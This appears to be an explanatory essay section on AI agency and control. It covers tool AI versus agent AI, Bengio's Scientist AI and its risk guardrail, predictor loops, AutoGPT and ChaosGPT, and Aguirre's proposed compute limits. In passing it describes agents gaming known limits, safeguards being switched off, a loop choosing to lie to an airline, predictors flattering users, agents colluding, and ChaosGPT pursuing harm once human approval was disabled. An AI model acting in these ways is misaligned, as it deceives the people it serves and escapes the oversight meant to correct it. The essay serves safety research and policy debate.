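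Tomašev and colleagues point out other weaknesses. Safety checks cost money, so careful agents could lose business to careless ones unless customers paid more for certified safety. Agents might also learn to stay just below any known limit, so some limits would have to be secret. Whoever controlled the central systems for identity and monitoring, whether a company or the agents themselves, could turn the safeguards off.

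### Would the network have aims of its own?

Even a generally capable network might remain a market. Tomašev and colleagues describe AGI in this form as a "state of affairs" rather than an entity. Each agent would work for its own customer and finish its part when it delivered the result. The network as a whole would have no budget, memory or plan. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reports that agents on Moltbook ignored the feedback they received, and that no lasting leaders or shared memory emerged. A population like that can't maintain a collective goal, though agents paid to finish work together would have more reason to keep records and follow leaders.

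Anderson gives two reasons to expect groups with more ambitious aims. An agent with an ambitious goal has more reason to recruit others because it is more likely to need help. And if people or accidents break up some groups, those with the most persistent goals are the most likely to re-form. Anderson admits that the evidence from OpenAI's agents is mixed, because the group never pursued anything more ambitious than the answers to its test.

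These arguments are more plausible for groups within a network than for the network as a whole. Agents that regularly trade with each other could come to share a budget and a plan, as people in a firm do, but the wider market would still have no aims.

A single participant could also become a general agent by hiring the others. Suppose a customer has to be in Lisbon in June, and their assistant is a small model that does little except store that goal and pay other agents to achieve it. It hires one agent to plan the trip, another to check the plan against the medical records and a third to buy the ticket. When the airline cancels the flight in May, the assistant hires them again. While the money lasts, the assistant and the agents it hires can together handle almost anything the trip requires, and they keep working towards the same goal. The airline's agent would receive only an ordinary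 request for a ticket.

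## Proposals to build tools and withhold agency

The assistant that hired other agents for the Lisbon trip contributed little except a lasting goal and a budget. If those are enough to turn capable services into a general agent, one way to stay safe is to build AI that can do almost everything else and leave the goals to people. Researchers have proposed versions of this for more than a decade. Much of the disagreement is about whether people would still set the goals once companies competed to sell such systems.

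### Tool AI

In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a critique of the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. One of his objections, reprinted in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was that the institute had neglected the difference between tools and agents. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he could. It scores the possible routes and displays the best one. The driver can then take it, change the settings or ignore it.

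*Tools versus agents* quotes Karnofsky's definitions of the two kinds of system. Both first calculate which action would maximise some quantity, based on the data they have. A tool then summarises the calculation for a person, including the action's probable effects and other high-scoring actions. An agent carries out the action. Because both do the same difficult calculation, Karnofsky thought that people could easily set up most AI software as a tool. IBM's Watson gave its own answers on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could just as well have displayed its best candidate answers with a score for each.

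Suppose someone asks a powerful system to prevent human suffering, and it finds two plans, to kill everyone or to cure all diseases. An agent might carry out whichever plan scored higher, but a tool would summarize the plans for a person, who would reject the first.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, replied that June. He thought Google Maps was a misleading example because its programmers know exactly what makes a route good, and drivers can judge the result. A plan to cure a disease, he argued, would have too many consequences to list, so the tool would have to pick out the ones its users care about. Giving a machine knowledge of what its users care about is much of what makes a safe agent hard to build. He also thought that checking a powerful tool would take the same expertise as building a safe agent.

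A summary can leave out a fact as important as the blood clot. A tool could recommend a flight and accurately report its price, length and stopovers, and the customer would approve it without being reminded of the diagnosis. Yudkowsky was right that a tool for difficult problems needs an open-ended sense of what matters. The tool therefore has to be general, but it doesn't follow that it must have goals.

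Tool AI is designed not to hold goals over time or take actions. The developer enforces this by building software that only displays results, and the user enforces it by reading those results before acting on them. This safeguard weakens as plans get longer and users get busier.

### Why agents might win

In 2016 Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents would beat tools in two ways. The first advantage is economic, since a tool has to wait for a person. If a task has 100 steps and a model needs five seconds for each, an agent finishes in about eight minutes. If a person also spends five minutes approving each step, the task takes eight and a half hours. In financial trading, where a fraction of a second can matter, a tool that advises people can't compete.

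Branwen also argues that agents learn better because they can choose what to look at, what to try and how long to think. Suppose a medicine spoils above a certain temperature, and there are 1,000 possible temperatures to test. A system that chooses its own experiments can test the middle of the range, discard the half that the result rules out and repeat, so it needs at most ten tests. A system that receives results for randomly chosen temperatures needs about 1,500 on average, because its results must include both the highest safe temperature and the lowest harmful one.

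Separate services could provide much of both advantages. A person could approve a whole plan once, and the task would then take about 13 minutes, though somebody would have to decide what happens when the plan goes wrong. As for learning, the halving method is a few lines of code that stop when they find the temperature. One of Drexler's development services could propose experiments while another ran them. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that a system that only estimates probabilities can help design experiments by predicting which would be most informative.

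Branwen's learning argument has held up well, since OpenAI's o3 did better with a contest strategy it had learned than its predecessor did with a hand-built one. But choosing the next step of a calculation is different from holding a goal about the outside world. Developers can reward a model for solving a bounded problem and still have it stop afterwards. The economic argument is harder to answer, because it applies even when a tool and an agent are equally intelligent. According to *How to Count AIs* (2026), companies are rapidly making AI agents more capable because capable agents are profitable.

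### Scientist AI

A system that only answers questions could also develop aims of its own. Branwen points out that it might steer users towards easy questions, or make the world simpler so that its predictions came true. This could happen if developers rewarded it for long-run accuracy. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, whose lead author is the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, proposes Scientist AI, a design intended to avoid such incentives.

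Scientist AI has two parts. A *world model* generates theories that could explain the available data, and an *inference machine* estimates the probability of an answer to any question. Ideally, it averages the predictions of all the theories, giving each a weight proportional to

2^(−L) × P(data | theory)

where L is the theory's length in bits and the second term is how probable the theory makes the data. Suppose two theories explain a patient's records equally well, but one is two bits longer. The shorter theory gets a weight of 0.8 and the longer one 0.2. If the longer theory implies a 30% chance that a flight will cause serious harm and the shorter one implies no chance, the inference machine reports 6%. A system that had settled on the best theory would report zero.

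Bengio's team argues that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, ways to act on the world, and a preference for some outcomes over others. Their proposed Scientist AI would be highly intelligent, but it would have no preferences, keep no memory between questions, and act only by reporting probabilities. It would have general competence without agency, which makes it very different from a collection of narrow tools. The team accepts that narrow agents, such as self-driving cars, might be safe enough because they know so little, but warns that they could collude.

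In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) explain how training might produce such a system. Developers would first rewrite most of the training text as records of who claimed what. "The flight leaves at nine" would become "The airline's website stated on 3 May that the flight leaves at nine". The system would separately estimate whether the flight really leaves at nine. It could then learn to explain people's lies and ambitions without learning to imitate them.

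The training would also ignore what happens after the system releases an answer. Developers currently reward chatbots for answers that users approve of. LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio founded in 2025 to develop Scientist AI, argues in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) that this can lead to flattery and perhaps deception.

If the system needs to search the web or use a tool, separate code does this under rules that people can inspect. A guardrail then uses the predictor to estimate how much each answer would increase the risk of a specified harm, compared with giving no answer. It measures risk in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and withholds the answer if the increase reaches a set limit. With a limit of 0.5, it would block an answer that raised the risk from 1% to 2%, an increase of 0.70, but allow one that raised it from 1% to 1.2%, an increase of 0.18. Ten answers of the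 second kind could together raise the risk to 6%. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the risks from acceptable answers can add up, and that developers would have to check the whole sequence.

Their main theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would cause too much harm even behind the guardrail. The theorem states that

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

If the possible predictors are grouped by how well they score in training, R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training begins, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

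Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, a predictor guards a mental-health chatbot and would have to misjudge 100 messages to each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors make any given error and the errors are independent, the share that make all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. But one mistaken belief, such as that flattery is harmless, could cause all the errors at once, making the share closer to 1%. They say the theorem doesn't assume independence. But it does assume a limit on C, and they have no practical way to calculate either C or R. The theorem therefore identifies what developers would need to show, but the evidence for that is still mostly informal.

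LawZero hadn't released a Scientist AI by late 2026. Its research page lists papers, including an experiment on whether other developers' language models can detect changes to their internal activity. The safety paper gives requirements for rewriting the training text but no finished method. In November, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reported that LawZero planned to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, beginning with a guardrail that would block harmful actions by systems such as Claude and Gemini.

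Like tool AI, Scientist AI is designed not to hold goals. Its developers enforce this through training, so the approach relies less than tool AI does on users reading carefully. But the safety argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse, groups of interacting predictors, or agents that people build around a predictor. Customers would have good reason to build such agents. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* cites an estimate that human-level AI would be worth about $10 quadrillion, and argues that competition between companies and between countries favours systems that act for themselves.

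### From predictor to agent

The shortest route from a predictor to an agent is the loop from the start of this discussion, in which someone asks a system what to do, does it and reports the result. A program can do the same without a person:

1. Send the predictor the goal, a record of events so far and a list of possible actions.
2. Obtain the probability that each action will lead to the goal.
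3. Carry out the action with the highest probability.
4. Add the result to the record and start again, unless the goal has been reached.

Suppose the airline cancels the customer's flight in May and the only other airline wants a doctor's approval before it will carry someone with a recent blood clot. The predictor might return these estimates:

| Action | Customer reaches the wedding | Serious harm |
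|---|---|---|
| Wait for the first airline to offer another flight | 60% | 0.1% |
| Ask the doctor, then book if the doctor agrees | 85% | 0.2% |
| Book now and claim that the doctor has agreed | 95% | 4% |

The loop would choose to lie to the airline, even though every prediction was honest. A guardrail that rejected any action with more than a 1% chance of serious harm would make the loop ask the doctor instead. Honest predictions make such a guardrail possible, but the person who builds the loop has to include it.

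This loop does only one of the six jobs of a coordination layer, holding the goal over time, though it also provides a memory and a connection to the outside world. The predictor has to combine the diagnosis with the airline's rules and plan ahead, because the value of asking the doctor depends on what the customer can do afterwards. The probabilities settle conflicts between actions and, if each action uses a different service, route the work. The system can gain a new part only if the list of actions includes one such as writing a program, and some component can write it. A list that a person fixes in advance limits the whole system to those actions, but if a language model writes the list, the system can respond to situations that nobody expected.

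The loop adds agency but leaves the predictor as general or as narrow as it was. A loop around a model that predicts only airfares could check prices every hour until June but would never take the blood clot into account, whereas a loop around a general model could.

The predictor stays the same throughout, which makes it hard to say where the agent is. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that whether a system has goals in a meaningful sense depends on the point of view we choose. Even a rock could have the goal of rolling down a hill if the definition were loose enough. If we examine the predictor alone, it looks like a fixed function, since it always gives the same output for the same input. If we include the loop, the system changes its behaviour when the airline cancels. The wider view is the useful one for safety because it includes the part that spends money and sends messages.

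People tried this in public soon after GPT-4 came out. In March 2023, the game developer Toran Bruce Richards released AutoGPT, a free program that ran the model in a loop. The user entered a role and up to five goals. At each turn the model wrote its reasoning, a plan, a criticism of the plan and one command, such as a web search. AutoGPT ran the command and sent the result back to the model. Users normally approved each command, but they could turn off the approval step. Within weeks, somebody turned it off and gave a version called ChaosGPT the goal of destroying humanity. It searched for information about nuclear weapons and posted on Twitter, but made no progress toward that goal.

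AutoGPT seldom finished complicated tasks either. It repeated itself, lost track of what it had done and ran up bills. Errors also built up over long tasks, as they do in teams of models. Since 2023, developers have trained models to use tools and recover from mistakes, and the models can take in much more text at once. The best can now complete software tasks that would take a person many hours. The basic loop has changed much less than the models inside it, so a loop that fails today may work with a newer model.

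### Can separate parts hold the pieces of agency?

In *Decomposing Agency* (2024), Owen Cotton-Barratt and Raymond Douglas divide agency into four components: goals, planning, awareness of the situation, and the ability to carry out actions. Different people can supply these components, though it is easy to assume they belong together because each person has all four. For example, a family building a house can set the goal, hire an architect to plan and a surveyor to examine the site, and pay a builder to do the work. AI systems could also specialise in one component each, and people could combine them when needed.

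The division shows how the proposals differ:

| Arrangement | Goals | Planning | Awareness | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Maps | Driver | Software | Driver and software | Driver |
| Drexler's open agency | People | Competing models | Monitors | Separate services with budgets |
| Loop around a predictor | Text that the loop stores | Predictor | Record that the loop keeps | Tools connected to the loop |

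Each arrangement as a whole has all four components, so dividing them among separate parts doesn't prevent the whole from being an agent. In the first two arrangements, one of the parts is a person, who can stop the rest by refusing to continue. The loop has no such person unless its builder adds one.

Separation still has the advantages Drexler claimed for open agencies: the planner has no goal of its own to defend, and people can read its plans. A divided system has no automatic connection between its parts, and whoever controls the connections has to keep it that way. They will be under pressure to remove the gaps, since every handover takes time and can lose information. For instance, giving the planner the medical records would help it account for the clot, and letting it buy the ticket would save the customer a step, but together these changes would put planning, awareness and the power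 to act in one place.

### Legal limits

All these proposals rely on developers or users to withhold something that competitors can add. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, wants governments to enforce such limits. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he says the main danger is the combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. AlphaFold, for example, is highly capable in its subject but neither general nor autonomous, and self-driving cars and simple chatbots also lack at least one of the three. Aguirre argues that systems without all three could provide most of the benefits people want from AI.

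His rules would get stricter as a system combined more of the three properties. Developers of systems with all three would need government approval in advance, based on evidence that the risks were acceptably low. They would also be liable for harm even if nobody had been careless, and senior executives could be personally responsible. Narrower or more passive systems would face lighter rules, so companies would have a financial reason to build tools.

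Aguirre also proposes an outright limit on computation. No one could use more than 10²⁷ operations to train a model or run one at more than 10²⁰ operations per second. A computer running at the speed limit would take about 116 days to reach the training limit. Governments could enforce the limits through the specialised chips that AI needs, because only a few companies can make the most advanced ones. The chips could report their location and stop working without a valid licence.

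Computation is much easier to measure than autonomy. The international standard quoted in *How to Count AIs* defines an AI agent as an automated entity that senses its environment, responds to it and acts to achieve its goals, which could arguably include a thermostat. But computation is only a rough guide to what a system can do. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year, a model that takes 10²⁸ operations to train today would fit under the limit in a little over two years, so the limit would have to fall over time to keep the same systems out of reach.

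Aguirre's proposal withholds the combination of goal-directed action and general ability, rather than any single coordination job. It faces pressure from companies that want to sell agents and from countries that fear falling behind. An agreement between governments could reduce both pressures, since those who complied wouldn't lose to rivals who ignored the rules. But it would have to include the main AI powers, and each would need a way to check that the others were complying.

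The rules would also have to apply to whoever connects the parts, because a developer could sell a general model that takes no actions and a customer could add a loop that lets it act within hours. Similarly, 10,000 agents each running at 10¹⁶ operations per second would together reach Aguirre's limit, although each alone would be far below it. Regulators would have to decide when separate agents count as one system, and on an open network the agents might have thousands of different owners.
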